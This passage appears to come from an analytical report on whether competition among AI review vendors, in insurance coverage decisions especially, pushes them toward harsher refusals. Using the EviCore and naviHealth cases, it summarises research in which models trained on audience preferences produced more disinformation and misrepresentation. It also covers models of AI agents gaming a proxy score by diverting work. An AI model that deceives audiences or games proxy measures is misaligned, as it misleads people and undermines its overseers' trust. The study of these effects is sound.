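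The vendors in the model have unusual motives, but this makes little difference. They care about what the user ends up doing, whether or not she chose their system, whereas a review company presumably cares more about winning the contract. But a company that mainly wants the contract will offer whatever the insurer values most, so the insurer still gets what it wants.

How far the insurer's aims match the patient's depends on what a wrongful refusal costs the insurer. Call this cost L, averaged over all refusals of needed care, including those that have no consequences for the insurer at all. In the earlier example, Ash, Birch and Cedar refused 20, 60 and 130 needed treatments. Subtracting L for each of these from the vendors' savings changes which vendor the insurer prefers:

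| Cost to the insurer of one wrongful refusal (L) | Ash | Birch | Cedar | Insurer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $120,000 | $180,000 | $240,000 | Cedar |
| $500 | $110,000 | $150,000 | $175,000 | Cedar |
| $1,000 | $100,000 | $120,000 | $110,000 | Birch |
| $2,000 | $80,000 | $60,000 | −$20,000 | Ash |

The insurer stops choosing Cedar, the harshest vendor, once L exceeds about $857, and it prefers Ash, the gentlest, once L exceeds $1,500. If L equalled the value of the lost treatment to the patient, the insurer would choose the vendor that is best for the insurer and patient combined. Competition would then also benefit the patient, because vendors would have to avoid wrongful refusals in order to win the contract.

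Appeals are the most direct source of such costs, but they may add little. Suppose one in ten patients appeals a wrongful refusal, every appeal succeeds, and the insurer then pays $1,000 for the treatment and $300 for handling the case. L is then $130. For L to reach $857, the other costs would have to average $727 per wrongful refusal. If one wrongful refusal in a hundred led to a lawsuit or a lost account, each lawsuit or lost account would have to cost the insurer about $73,000.

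Reputation is a less dependable check on insurers than it seems. Insurers dislike bad publicity, and a scandal could cost one more than it saved through years of refusing care. But when there is no scandal, the people who learn most about an insurer's refusals are those who need a lot of care, and they are also its most expensive members. The insurer may not mind losing them unless it is paid more to cover sicker people.

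Employers that buy coverage for their staff have more influence over an insurer than individual patients do. An employer that leaves takes all its workers with it, so a few complaints from a personnel department may count for more than hundreds from patients. But the employer also pays for much of the coverage and wants it to be cheap. It may object to the refusals it hears about and still welcome the lower price that the other refusals make possible.

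The effect of liability depends on what a court can award. If a patient can win at most the price of the refused treatment, the insurer risks little by refusing first and paying later. Damages for the harm that followed, or penalties for a whole pattern of refusals, could raise L well above $1,000.

Insurers and patients also agree on some things without any legal pressure. Both gain from quick approval of an uncontroversial request, and neither gains from a dangerous operation. Both want cheap treatment now if it avoids expensive treatment next year, as long as the patient is likely to stay with the insurer. On such matters the theorem is good news for patients, and more competition among vendors is better for them.

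The model assumes that the user can evaluate every system before choosing one. An insurer can evaluate systems for savings but hardly for wrongful refusals, so even an insurer that cared about patients might not get the system it wanted. An employer has the same difficulty identifying the good applicants that a screening system rejects.

Letting patients choose the vendor would not be enough either. The doctor's vendors had opposite biases, but vendors that all earn more when they refuse more are biased in the same direction. If every vendor values refusal over approval by at least 0.3 more than the patient does, so does every weighted mix of them, and the guarantee does not apply to the patient however many of these vendors compete.

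### What AI systems learn from an audience's choices

An experiment with language models gives some idea of what happens when people cannot check what they are choosing. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to win over simulated audiences. Both models have about eight billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The models wrote sales pitches for electronic goods, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about news articles. For each task, they worked from a factual text, such as a product description, and had instructions to stay truthful.

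The model wrote two messages for each text. Another language model played twenty people with different personalities, who each commented on the messages and picked one. In the simpler training method, the model learned to write more like the majority's choice. The other method, which El and Zou call text feedback, also trained it to predict the comments. El and Zou then had each trained model compete against its original version on new texts, and used a third model to check the messages for several kinds of misbehaviour.

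The trained models usually won more than half of these contests. After text feedback, Llama won 55.9% of contests in sales, 54.9% in elections and 52.4% on social media. Qwen won 50.5%, 53.0% and 57.5%. Real people also chose the trained Llama model's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons.

Misbehaviour mostly rose as well. These are the percentages of messages with each problem before and after text feedback:

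| Misbehaviour | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresenting the product | 0.91 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 26.69 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.97 |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.70 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
| Social media: encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.60 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.37 |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.66 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 5.53 |

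One sales pitch, for example, described a watch case as silicone although the product description did not mention the material. A post about a bombing changed the death toll from 78 to 80. Across both training methods, misbehaviour increased in 18 of 20 comparisons. Both exceptions were in Llama's disinformation on social media, which fell even as its posts became more popular.

Most of the increases are small in absolute terms, although the tripling of Qwen's disinformation on social media is much harder to dismiss. The 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing reported in the abstract is Llama's change from 2.28 to 2.60 percent, or about three more messages in a thousand. El and Zou ran the check three times, and in two of the runs the rate was 2.54 percent both before and after training. The abstract also pairs this rise with a 6.3 percent gain in sales, but that gain came from the other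 training method, under which misrepresentation rose by only 5.7 percent.

It is also doubtful that the misbehaviour won over the audience. Qwen trained with the simpler method had the largest relative increase in misrepresentation, from 0.91 to 1.43 percent, but won only 0.08 points more than an even split. Perhaps the training made it careless without making it persuasive. When El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, sex, education and income instead of personality, misbehaviour rose in only 13 of 20 comparisons. Populism and misrepresentation still increased in all cases, while the results for disinformation and unsafe encouragement were mixed.

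The experiment is evidence about how AI vendors adapt to buyers, not about how buyers select among vendors. Its victims also differ from those of review software, because the simulated customers who chose a misleading pitch were the ones it misled. They saw the pitches but not the product descriptions, so they could not penalise invented claims. El and Zou note that real users have other knowledge and might punish fabrication. An insurer that sees a vendor's savings but not its mistakes is much like the simulated customers, except that the mistakes harm someone else.

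A vendor that builds on another company's model may also be limited by that company's rules. When El and Zou tried to train an OpenAI model on election material through OpenAI's service, the service rejected the job. They found no comparable barrier for sales or social media.

### Prices and natural selection

Prices could restrain misaligned AI even where buyers are bad at judging it. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026), a Bank for International Settlements paper, models firms that hand computing capacity to an AI agent. The agent's objective combines the firm's profit with a proxy score, such as the result of a test it can pass without doing the underlying job, so it diverts some capacity from useful work to raising the score. If agents everywhere divert more, firms have less use for workers, and wages fall. Lower wages make the remaining useful AI work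 more profitable, which gives the agents an incentive to divert less.

Another effect works in the opposite direction. Pinter assumes that diversion raises the risk of a loss that hits all firms and reduces profits but not the proxy score. A higher risk therefore makes useful work less attractive to the agents, so they divert even more. In one numerical illustration, the same economy could settle with agents diverting about 3 percent of their capacity or about 87 percent, depending on what they expected other agents to do. Pinter asked leading AI models for realistic values, and their central answers implied little diversion. This is a weak basis for an estimate, as the paper more or less acknowledges.

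Price discipline can fail patients because it protects profits. The firm owners Pinter describes do not want their agents to chase the proxy score, because the owners lose money when that happens. An insurer may lose nothing when its vendor refuses needed care, and then prices do not change to correct the problem.

Evolutionary models, like the premise about persistence, concern which AI systems spread. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models an economy in which AI-run machines produce both consumer goods and more machines. A machine whose software puts too much output into new machines reproduces faster than one that serves consumers. If buyers can see exactly what the software does, software like this falls in price, firms use it less, and it dies out. But if buyers see only a noisy signal of performance, however accurate, the only stable outcome is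 an economy that produces machines and nothing for people. This is because a very slight bias toward making machines is almost undetectable but still gives the machine a reproductive advantage. As the bias gets smaller, the market penalty shrinks much faster than the advantage.

This extreme result depends on software that copies itself, whereas review software spreads when insurers buy it. The reasoning about small faults is still useful. An insurer might notice if a vendor refused 130 needed treatments in a thousand requests but miss the difference between 20 and 25, and a vendor could move from one figure to the other in steps that no buyer would detect. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) reaches a related conclusion. In its model, alignment puts a system at a disadvantage, and selection eliminates alignment entirely unless humans reward aligned systems more than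 others.

*Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) asks whether AI agents could keep one another aligned. In the paper, agents grow hops and barley, trade to make beer, and divide the beer between humans and the expansion of their own farms. Agents that share with humans expand more slowly, so selfish ones soon replace them. Sharing lasts longer if agents refuse to trade with those that do not share, but agents that always refuse do badly once they are in the minority. Pragmatic agents, which share and exclude non-sharers only while enough of the population does the same, keep sharing the longest.

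Chassang also applies the lesson to firms. An insurer that pays extra for a gentler vendor is at a disadvantage if its rivals do not. It might keep paying for longer under an agreement that takes effect only when most insurers have joined. The model assumes that every agent can read its trading partners' principles before dealing with them, which insurers cannot normally do with a rival's review software.

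*The Selfish Machine* objects to biological analogies of this kind because people who plan ahead do the selecting in a market. They can choose docile and obedient AI if they want it, so competition need not favour selfish systems. This is a fair objection to the idea that AI must evolve to serve itself, but it offers patients little reassurance, because a system that obeys the insurer perfectly can still refuse them needed care.

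### Markets in which clients choose their judge

In some older markets, clients choose the firms that judge them, and outsiders rely on those judgments. These markets offer evidence that does not depend on a model. The best-documented case is New York's emissions tests, where garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars.

A garage earns little from the test itself, but by failing a car it risks losing the owner's repair business, which according to Bennett and colleagues can be worth thousands of dollars a year. They cite estimates from California, Mexico and New York that garages fraudulently pass 20 to 50 percent of the cars that should fail. A mechanic can temporarily alter the car or test a different one in its place. In a 2001 undercover audit in Salt Lake City, nearly 10 percent of garages openly tested a different car.

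The study also found that competition increased leniency significantly more for the cars whose results were easiest to fake. These were cars built before 1996, which inspectors tested at the tailpipe; they tested newer cars through the car's own computer. Each additional competitor had a smaller effect than the one before, though the effect remained positive up to the sixth. The main change was at the extremes, where the number of strict garages fell.

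Credit ratings are another such market. A company that issues bonds pays an agency to rate them, and investors use the rating to judge the risk of default. Moody's and Standard & Poor's long dominated the business, and regulators and legislators had called for more competition. Competition increased when a third agency, Fitch, grew into a serious rival. In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) treated Fitch's growth as a natural experiment and examined the ratings of the two established agencies.

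The ratings went up, but they correlated less with the interest rates that investors demanded and became worse at predicting defaults. Safer borrowers could explain the rise, but not why the ratings predicted defaults less well. The Harvard Business School summary in beSpacific's *Harvard* (2010) gives the study period as ten years and suggests that competition weakened the agencies' concern for their reputations. An earlier draft, *Reputation and competition* (Becker and Milbourn, 2009), describes the new ratings as more friendly to the issuers.

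A good reputation is worth protecting if it brings profits for years to come. Competition reduces those profits and makes losing a client today more likely, so an agency has less to gain from being strict. If AI vendors behave similarly, a new entrant with one large contract up for renewal would be less careful than an established firm with a reputation to protect. Bennett and colleagues found this difference between new and established garages.

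Credit ratings also involve selection in the strict sense. Competition Policy International's *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* quotes a complaint that "ratings quality has surprisingly few friends" and that clients in some sectors chose whichever agency required the least extra investor protection for its top rating. An agency that kept its standards could therefore lose business even if no rival had changed its own. This pattern may not hold for all ratings. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which studies ratings of government debt, reports conditions that weaken the tendency to inflate ratings for market share.

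The economist Andrei Shleifer made a more general argument in 2004. As Bennett and colleagues summarise it, competition in developing countries forces firms to bribe officials. A company that pays a customs officer to overlook part of its duty can sell its goods for less, and an honest rival has to do the same or lose customers. These firms gain by cutting their costs, unlike the garages, and insurers could put similar pressure on one another. An insurer with 10,000 members and the 1,000 requests in the earlier example saves another $120,000 by switching from Ash to Cedar, enough to lower premiums by $12 per member a year. Insurers that stayed with Ash would look expensive, so competition for members would give them a reason to choose the harsher vendor.

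Bennett and colleagues add that in some theoretical models, including Shleifer's, a monopoly produces less corruption than two competing firms. Monopoly is still not a good remedy. A review company with no rivals can't lose clients to them, but its clients still want savings, and patients would have even less chance of getting a better vendor.

Pleasing the client meant leniency in the emissions and bond markets, but it can mean harshness where insurers, employers and lenders choose the judge:

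| Market | Who chooses the judge | What the chooser wants | Who suffers from a bad judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions tests | Car owner | A pass | People who breathe the exhaust |
| Bond ratings | Borrowing company | A high rating | Investors |
| Coverage review | Insurer | Lower spending | Patients refused needed care |
| Applicant screening | Employer | Good staff at low cost | Good applicants turned away |
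| Credit scoring | Lender | Profitable loans | Reliable borrowers refused |

The comparison fits coverage review best, because the insurer gains directly from a refusal. An employer gains nothing from rejecting a good applicant, and a lender loses the interest on a loan that the borrower would have repaid. Employers and lenders therefore share some interests with the people they judge, so competition should do less damage in hiring and lending. A lender might even prefer a vendor that approves too many people.

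The legal risks differ too. A garage that passes a failing car breaks the law and can lose its licence, yet garages still did it to please customers. Rules on coverage often leave room for judgment, so a review company can refuse more requests without clearly breaking the rules. Customer pressure could therefore affect vendors more than it affected garages. The effect would be strongest for treatments with vague criteria, which are the nearest equivalent to the old tailpipe test.

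The harm from such competition sometimes cancels out, however. Bennett and colleagues mention a study of liver-transplant centres, which competed for organs by exaggerating how ill their patients were. Because all the centres exaggerated, the livers went to much the same patients as if everyone had been honest. Refusals of care do not cancel out, because a patient who loses a needed operation is no better off if other insurers' patients lose theirs.

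The strongest reason for caution is that AI vendors can compete on price, while New York's garages could not. That restriction made leniency more tempting for the garages, and Bennett and colleagues limit some of their conclusions to markets with restricted prices. In principle, a gentle vendor could keep its clients by lowering its fee, but the reduction may not be enough to match a harsher vendor's savings. Cedar saves the insurer $120 more per request than Ash does, so if Ash charges less than $120 to review a request, it could still lose the contract even if it waived its fee.

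## Private health insurance: vendors that decide on coverage

Insurers gain directly from refusing care, so a preference for harsh vendors should be easier to find here than in hiring or lending. The largest US review company is EviCore, which handles requests for about 100 million people, or one in three insured Americans. In 2024 ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, and the Capitol Forum, a news service, published an investigation of the company. They used internal documents, company data and dozens of interviews, some with former employees who explained how EviCore's software works. Almost all of these people spoke anonymously because they still worked in the industry, so their accounts are hard to check.

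### EviCore's review threshold

EviCore reviews specialised and expensive care, such as scans, cancer treatment and heart procedures, for more than 100 insurers. Two companies merged to form it in 2014, and the insurer Cigna took it over in 2018. Its clients include Cigna's rivals UnitedHealthcare and Aetna.

When a doctor's office enters a request, an algorithm that some insiders call "the dial" estimates the request's chance of approval. If the estimate is high enough, the algorithm approves the request at once. Otherwise the request goes to nurses and doctors, who compare it with EviCore's own medical guidelines. The algorithm cannot deny a request, and only a doctor can issue a final denial.

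EviCore can change the score below which requests go to review. Former employees gave 75 and 95 percent as examples. Suppose that out of 1,000 requests, 600 score above 95 percent, 240 score between 75 and 95, and 160 score below 75. Suppose the scores accurately predict the chance of approval, and average 85 percent in the middle group and 50 percent in the lowest. With the threshold at 75, reviewers see 160 requests and refuse 80. Raising it to 95 sends them 400 requests, of which they refuse 116, so denials rise by 45 percent even though the reviewers are no stricter.

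The 36 extra refusals could be good or bad for patients. A former account executive said a human reader can notice doubtful points that the algorithm misses. But Gail Miller, a doctor who worked for EviCore, had to decide at least 15 cases an hour and often reviewed requests from outside her specialty. A 2018 CMS audit also found that EviCore had contributed to inappropriate denials for 30 patients of one insurer because its cancer guidelines were out of date.

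Arkansas requires companies to publish their denial rates. Since 2021 EviCore has refused almost 20 percent of requests there, in full or in part. ProPublica compares this with about 7 percent in 2022 in Medicare Advantage, the private plans that older Americans can choose instead of traditional Medicare. The two rates are not directly comparable, because the 7 percent covers all kinds of care, whereas EviCore specialises in the expensive kinds that insurers are most likely to question. A fair comparison would need two reviewers' denial rates for the same treatments.

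### Changes by the vendor and orders from insurers

According to several former employees, EviCore sometimes adjusted the algorithm without its clients' knowledge because it was not saving them enough money to prove its value. One former employee, who had worked on the technology, said business leaders wanted evidence that its impact was strong enough to justify the contracts. Another recalled executives asking for closer attention to the guidelines in one client's reviews because "we're not showing savings". If these accounts are accurate, this is an example of adaptation, since the vendor made its decisions harsher to keep its clients, although they had not asked it to.

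EviCore told ProPublica that it bases decisions solely on its guidelines and does not interpret them differently for different clients. Cigna added that the teams that develop the algorithm and deal with clients work separately from the reviewers. This separation would not prevent what the former employees describe, because a higher threshold leads to more denials even if the reviewers don't know about it.

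Insurers also asked for changes themselves. A former employee who worked with EviCore's data said Aetna and Cigna had requested "high touch" plans, which send more cases to review and so produce more denials. Aetna did not directly say whether it used such plans, but said it never automates denials on medical grounds. Cigna did not answer the question. When doctors or employers complained about refusals, insurers could also ask EviCore to be less strict, and EviCore then adjusted the algorithm to approve more. Both kinds of request let the buyer influence how strict the vendor is, and the second shows that complaints can make a vendor more lenient if they reach the buyer.

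Employers want different things from insurers. *Five major companies pledge faster, electronic prior authorizations* (LaPointe, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and other employers agreed to reform prior authorization in the health plans they fund for their staff. Three days later, *Kraft Heinz, Ralph Lauren among large employers suing UnitedHealth* (Emerson, 2026) reported that six employers were suing UnitedHealth for allegedly approving claims improperly and charging undisclosed fees. An insurer that wants to keep both groups as customers has reason to order different settings for different employers.

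EviCore's contracts also affect how much it gains from denials. Some insurers pay a flat rate for reviews. Under the more lucrative "risk contracts", EviCore takes responsibility for paying the claims. If an insurer has been spending $10 million a year on MRI scans and EviCore reduces that to $9 million, EviCore keeps the $1 million difference or splits it with the insurer. EviCore doesn't get this direct reward under a flat rate, but it still needs to show savings when the contract is up for renewal.

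Dave Jones, a former California insurance commissioner, told ProPublica that changing the number of reviews did not appear to violate any standard. He was more troubled by pay that depends on reducing claims, because the law requires insurers to evaluate requests objectively.

### What insurers want from a reviewer

EviCore promised insurers a 3-to-1 return: for every dollar they paid EviCore, they would spend three dollars less on medical care and other costs. By this measure, a reviewer that approves every request is only an expense. EviCore's salespeople also boasted of a 15 percent increase in denials. The investigation gives no baseline, but if the increase is relative, an insurer that had refused 100 requests would refuse 115.

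These sales claims are the best evidence of selection in the EviCore case, since salespeople presumably mention what they expect to win contracts. They indicate what EviCore thought insurers wanted, but not why any insurer signed. A former sales executive said insurers did not explicitly demand more denials but asked about "controlling the spend". The large insurers told ProPublica they hired EviCore to make sure care was safe and necessary while holding down the cost of inappropriate treatment.

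In slides for a 2019 meeting about its work for Vermont's Medicaid programme, the state's public insurance for people on low incomes, EviCore credited denials with helping to lower the cost of heart scans. The quarterly denial rate had ranged from 6.1 percent to almost 15 percent. In a little over a year, doctors' requests had also fallen by 16 percent for radiology and 38 percent for cardiology. EviCore calls this the "sentinel effect" and attributes it to doctors ordering fewer inappropriate tests. Doctors say that such companies wear them down until they stop requesting legitimate ones. Under either explanation, treatments that doctors no longer request count towards savings but don't appear in figures on denials or appeals.

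Vermont said EviCore had helped it make sound decisions for both its budget and its patients, and that denying care was never the goal. It later ended the contract because the state no longer required approval for advanced scans, not because a rival vendor was harsher or more lenient.

Insurers may value other things about EviCore. Black Book Research's *eviCore by Evernorth Rated #1* (2026), a press release about a survey of clients, credits the company with good workflow, policy governance and support for clinical decisions. This is weak evidence, but a vendor can win contracts by being easy to work with.

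### naviHealth at UnitedHealthcare

An insurer's denials can be compared before and after it handed its reviews to the vendor naviHealth. NaviHealth manages post-acute care, the care patients receive after a hospital stay. Its nH Predict software estimates how long a patient will need such care, based on similar patients. For one patient who entered a nursing facility in June 2019, it projected 16.6 days. According to the patient's attorney, naviHealth refused further coverage on the 17th day.

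The main source on what followed is *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. The staff reviewed more than 280,000 pages from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers. The government pays these insurers a fixed amount per member, so they keep what they do not spend on care. UnitedHealthcare refused a growing share of requests for post-acute care:

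| Year | Post-acute requests refused | Changes at UnitedHealthcare |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 8.7% | Starts using nH Predict in July |
| 2020 | 10.9% | Its parent's subsidiary Optum buys naviHealth in May |
| 2021 | 16.3% | Starts moving post-acute care to naviHealth; tentatively approves an automated review model |
| 2022 | 22.7% | NaviHealth manages post-acute care for the full year |

UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for admissions to skilled nursing facilities, which offer short-term nursing and therapy, rose from 1.4 to 12.6 percent between 2019 and 2022. Its denial rate for all care rose only from 7.3 to 7.6 percent.

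The timing suggests that naviHealth contributed to the increase, but other changes happened around the same time. Denials were rising before the move, and UnitedHealthcare was automating other parts of its review process. Medicare had also relaxed some admission rules during the pandemic, which may have changed which patients hospitals requested places for. Even if naviHealth caused the whole increase, this would be selection only if it was already that strict before UnitedHealthcare hired it, rather than tightening its reviews later to suit its new owner, which would be adaptation.

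Humana had used naviHealth as a contractor since 2017. In 2022 it refused 6.3 percent of requests for skilled nursing facilities, half of UnitedHealthcare's rate. *Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care*, a statement from Senator Richard Blumenthal's office, reports that Humana's rate had risen to 13.5 percent by June 2024. The hiring of naviHealth in 2017 cannot explain this later increase, although Humana may have given it more of the work. An insurer's own instructions can also affect denials. Humana's denials for long-term hospitals rose by 54 percent between 2020 and 2022, after it trained its reviewers on requests for that kind of care.

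### What internal papers say about choosing tools

The Senate subcommittee's documents rarely concern competing bids, but they show how insurers judged tools they were considering. In April 2021, a UnitedHealthcare committee learned that an automated approval model had led to quicker reviews and more denials in initial tests. According to the minutes, denials rose because reviewers had found evidence against treatment that was missed in the original review. The committee tentatively approved the model the following month.

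This is the clearest example of an insurer adopting a tool after learning that it increased denials. The increase may not have been the reason, since the committee also knew that the model saved time. The model was also UnitedHealthcare's own, so the decision is weak evidence of how the insurer compares outside vendors. If the explanation in the minutes was correct, the model may have improved the reviews.

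In a 2019 presentation, CVS estimated that it had saved more than $660 million in the previous year by refusing requests for inpatient care. When it tested a model designed to maximise approvals, it found that the model threatened profits because it approved too many cases that the company thought should be refused. In 2021 CVS began using Post-Acute Analytics, which used AI to reduce spending on skilled nursing facilities. The company first expected to save about $4 million a year, but within seven months it projected that an expanded version would save more than $77 million over three years.

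CVS also considered reducing the number of treatments that needed approval, but gave the plan a lower priority because the lost savings were "too large to move forward". Its denial rate for post-acute care stayed fairly stable between 2019 and 2022. The number of post-acute requests it put through prior authorization grew by 57.5 percent, while its membership grew by about 40 percent. An insurer can therefore refuse more care by requiring approval more often, without using a harsher vendor or raising its denial rate.

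EviCore handled more than 60 percent of prior authorization requests for CVS, which owns Aetna. Its denial rates for CVS remained stable over the same four years, although the number of requests grew significantly. If EviCore was constantly tightening its reviews to please clients, it did not do so for CVS.

### A comparison of reviewers

The closest thing to a comparison of vendors is *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, published in June 2026 by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG). It covers requests for care in skilled nursing facilities that 19 Medicare Advantage insurers received in June 2024. NaviHealth handled half of the requests and refused 14 percent of those. Insurers that reviewed requests themselves refused 11 percent, and other contractors refused 9 percent.

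Who reviews a request seems to matter, and the contractor with the most work was also stricter than the others on average. Selection would produce this pattern. But naviHealth belongs to the same group as UnitedHealthcare, the largest of the insurers, so it did not have to win all its work in open competition. Its clients may also have had different patients or given it stricter instructions.

Denial rates varied far more between insurers, from 0.4 to 23 percent, than between kinds of reviewer. Averages hide some of the variation between contractors, but the range suggests that much depends on the insurer. The Medicare Rights Center, a patient advocacy group, points to the inspector general's finding that for-profit plans refused this care more often than non-profit ones.

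A companion report, HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, covers two more expensive kinds of care: long-term hospitals, for patients who are seriously ill for weeks, and inpatient rehabilitation, for patients recovering from a stroke, for example. Becker's Payer Issues' *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* reports that naviHealth refused 73 percent of requests for long-term hospitals and 68 percent for inpatient rehabilitation, higher rates than those of insurers' own reviewers or other contractors. Yet UnitedHealth has told a court that naviHealth does not use nH Predict in either setting, so the high denial rates there must have another cause, such as naviHealth's staff, its guidelines or its clients' instructions.

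### What appeals reveal

Few patients or doctors appeal, but they often win when they do. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026), by a health policy research organisation, sets out the inspector general's figures for all three kinds of facility. Multiplying the share of denials that people appealed by the share of appeals they won gives the last column:

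| Facility | Requests refused | Denials appealed | Appeals won | All denials reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% |

The 95 percent overturn rate covers only the denials that were appealed, which were fewer than one in five. Out of 1,000 requests for a skilled nursing facility, insurers refused about 120, and patients or doctors appealed 22 of those and won 21. Judging from the appeals alone, the number of wrong denials could be anywhere from 21, if everyone with a good case appealed, to about 114, if the other 98 denials were wrong just as often.

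A denial may have been justified even if it was overturned on appeal. AHIP, the insurers' lobby, told Becker's Payer Issues that the inspector general had disregarded the context of denials, such as missing documents. KFF adds that insurers may reverse a denial to avoid the next stage, where an independent reviewer could disagree with them and hurt the plan's quality rating. MedCity News (2026) reports that an industry group also objected that the figures are out of date, because insurers have since committed to improving the process.

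Even if these objections are right, delay still harms patients who eventually win coverage. KFF reports that an initial denial delayed care by five or six days on average, often while the patient waited in hospital.

Appeals also cost insurers little compared with what denials save them. According to the Senate subcommittee, a stay in a skilled nursing facility cost traditional Medicare about $14,650 on average in 2022, and 30 days of nursing visits at home cost about $1,907. Sending a patient home therefore saves about $12,743. If appeals reverse 17 percent of such decisions, the insurer still saves an average of about $10,600 per denial, before the cost of handling the appeals. Private insurers negotiate their own prices, but appeals would have to be far more common to remove the incentive.

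An insurer could reduce the cost of appeals further by predicting who will make them. In late 2022, UnitedHealthcare employees discussed using machine learning to flag requests that resembled earlier appeals. They said they wanted to make the correct decision early. The Senate subcommittee suspected that they cared less about wrongful denials in general than about those that patients were likely to challenge. The emails contain no evidence that the company used the idea. If a vendor did use it, its record on appeals would improve, but patients who do not appeal would be no better off.

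### The lawsuit over nH Predict

In 2023 the families of two deceased UnitedHealthcare members sued the insurer and naviHealth in a federal court in Minnesota, alleging that the companies used nH Predict in place of doctors to refuse care. Optum denies this. A spokesperson describes the tool as a guide to the help a patient may need, and says that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the plan's terms (*Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, Becker's Payer Issues).

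The judge dismissed several claims under state law because federal law overrides them, but allowed the breach of contract claims, which concern whether UnitedHealthcare kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) then required the company to hand over documents about how nH Predict works and what it was meant to achieve, though not its source code. The company must also produce documents about buying naviHealth to handle post-acute claims, including any savings it projected. These could show how much expected denials influenced the decision to buy the vendor, which the Senate subcommittee left unresolved.

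The answer may not become public for a long time. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gave the families until December 31, 2026 to ask the court to let them sue on behalf of all affected members. The case should be ready for trial around December 6, 2027.

The parties also dispute how much UnitedHealth could have to pay. According to *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), one way to measure damages would be how much members overpaid for insurance that did not deliver what it promised. If the court accepts this, a breach could cost the company much more than the price of the care it refused to cover. UnitedHealth wants to add a defence based on its rates having been filed with regulators, but the families say it waited too long.

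Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, describes social media posts that presented the lawsuit as new and misleadingly attributed a 90 percent error rate to the AI. The inspector general's figures could mislead in the same way. Insurers overturned 97 percent of naviHealth's nursing-facility denials that patients appealed, but this is not the error rate of all its denials, let alone of nH Predict.

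### Waste and needed care

Insurers have a serious argument that much of the care they refuse is unnecessary. They cite studies in which 20 to 45 percent of some treatments were wasteful or ineffective. In an earlier audit, which the Senate subcommittee cites, the inspector general examined a sample of prior authorization requests that Medicare Advantage insurers refused in 2019 and found that 13 percent met Medicare's coverage rules. By that standard, most of the refusals were legitimate. The audit is a better guide to the overall error rate than appeal results, because its sample did not depend on who appealed. But it covered all kinds of care and is several years old.

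Studies of patients' health also support the insurers. *Postacute Care Use and Outcomes Among Medicare Advantage vs Traditional Medicare Beneficiaries* followed 7.3 million people. Those in Medicare Advantage spent fewer days in post-acute care than those in traditional Medicare, but they died at similar rates and recovered slightly more physical function. Penn LDI, a health policy institute, concludes that traditional Medicare may be paying for unnecessary care.

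Ohio required its retired state employees to use a Medicare Advantage plan and then discontinued it, so patients did not choose to leave the plan. *Postacute Care for Medicare Advantage Enrollees Who Switched to Traditional Medicare* found that those who moved to traditional Medicare received more intensive care after leaving hospital, but their rates of death and readmission within 30 days did not change. The study recommends measuring how well patients can function over a longer period, since harm from too little rehabilitation might not appear within a month.

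Both studies make it unlikely that Medicare Advantage causes widespread serious harm by limiting post-acute care. They are less informative about particular vendors, because insurers also coordinate care and choose which hospitals and doctors to pay for. Averages can also hide harm to a small group. If insurers refuse 12 percent of requests and 13 percent of those refusals are wrong, fewer than 16 patients in 1,000 are refused care that the rules cover. Serious harm to some of them might not noticeably change the average death rate.

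Even a single refusal can be hard to classify. EviCore twice refused to approve a heart catheter examination for Little John Cupp, a 61-year-old welder insured through UnitedHealthcare, and later approved a stress test instead. The catheter examination typically costs about $3,500 and the stress test about $315. Cupp died of cardiac arrest the day after the stress test. Of four cardiology experts ProPublica asked about the case, three considered the catheter examination appropriate and one would have chosen the stress test.

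Cupp's daughter sued, but her lawyer dropped UnitedHealthcare and EviCore from the case. Federal law on employers' health plans favours insurers, which have to pay at most the cost of the refused treatment, with no punitive damages.

Regulators' penalties can be small too. Connecticut fined EviCore $16,000 for more than 77 violations in 196 files, or about $200 each. The same regulator found no problems at Carelon, the second-largest review company, which belongs to the insurer Elevance. In 2022, however, Carelon paid $13 million to settle a lawsuit alleging that it had earlier set its fax machines to accept only five to ten pages and then refused longer requests for lack of documents. Carelon denied this and admitted no fault.

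### The missing evidence of selection

There is no public record of an insurer choosing one vendor over others because it refused more care, or dropping a vendor because it was too lenient. EviCore's sales claims suggest that such decisions happen, and CVS's papers show that at least one large insurer valued tools by the spending they prevented. Direct evidence would have to come from bids, evaluation sheets or renewal decisions, which insurers do not normally publish.

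Data on denials at insurers that changed vendors could help researchers see whether insurers tend to move to the stricter vendor, and whether that vendor becomes even stricter afterwards. Researchers would need to know how strict both vendors were before the change, for the same treatments and similar patients. They would also need to know when the insurer changed its own settings.

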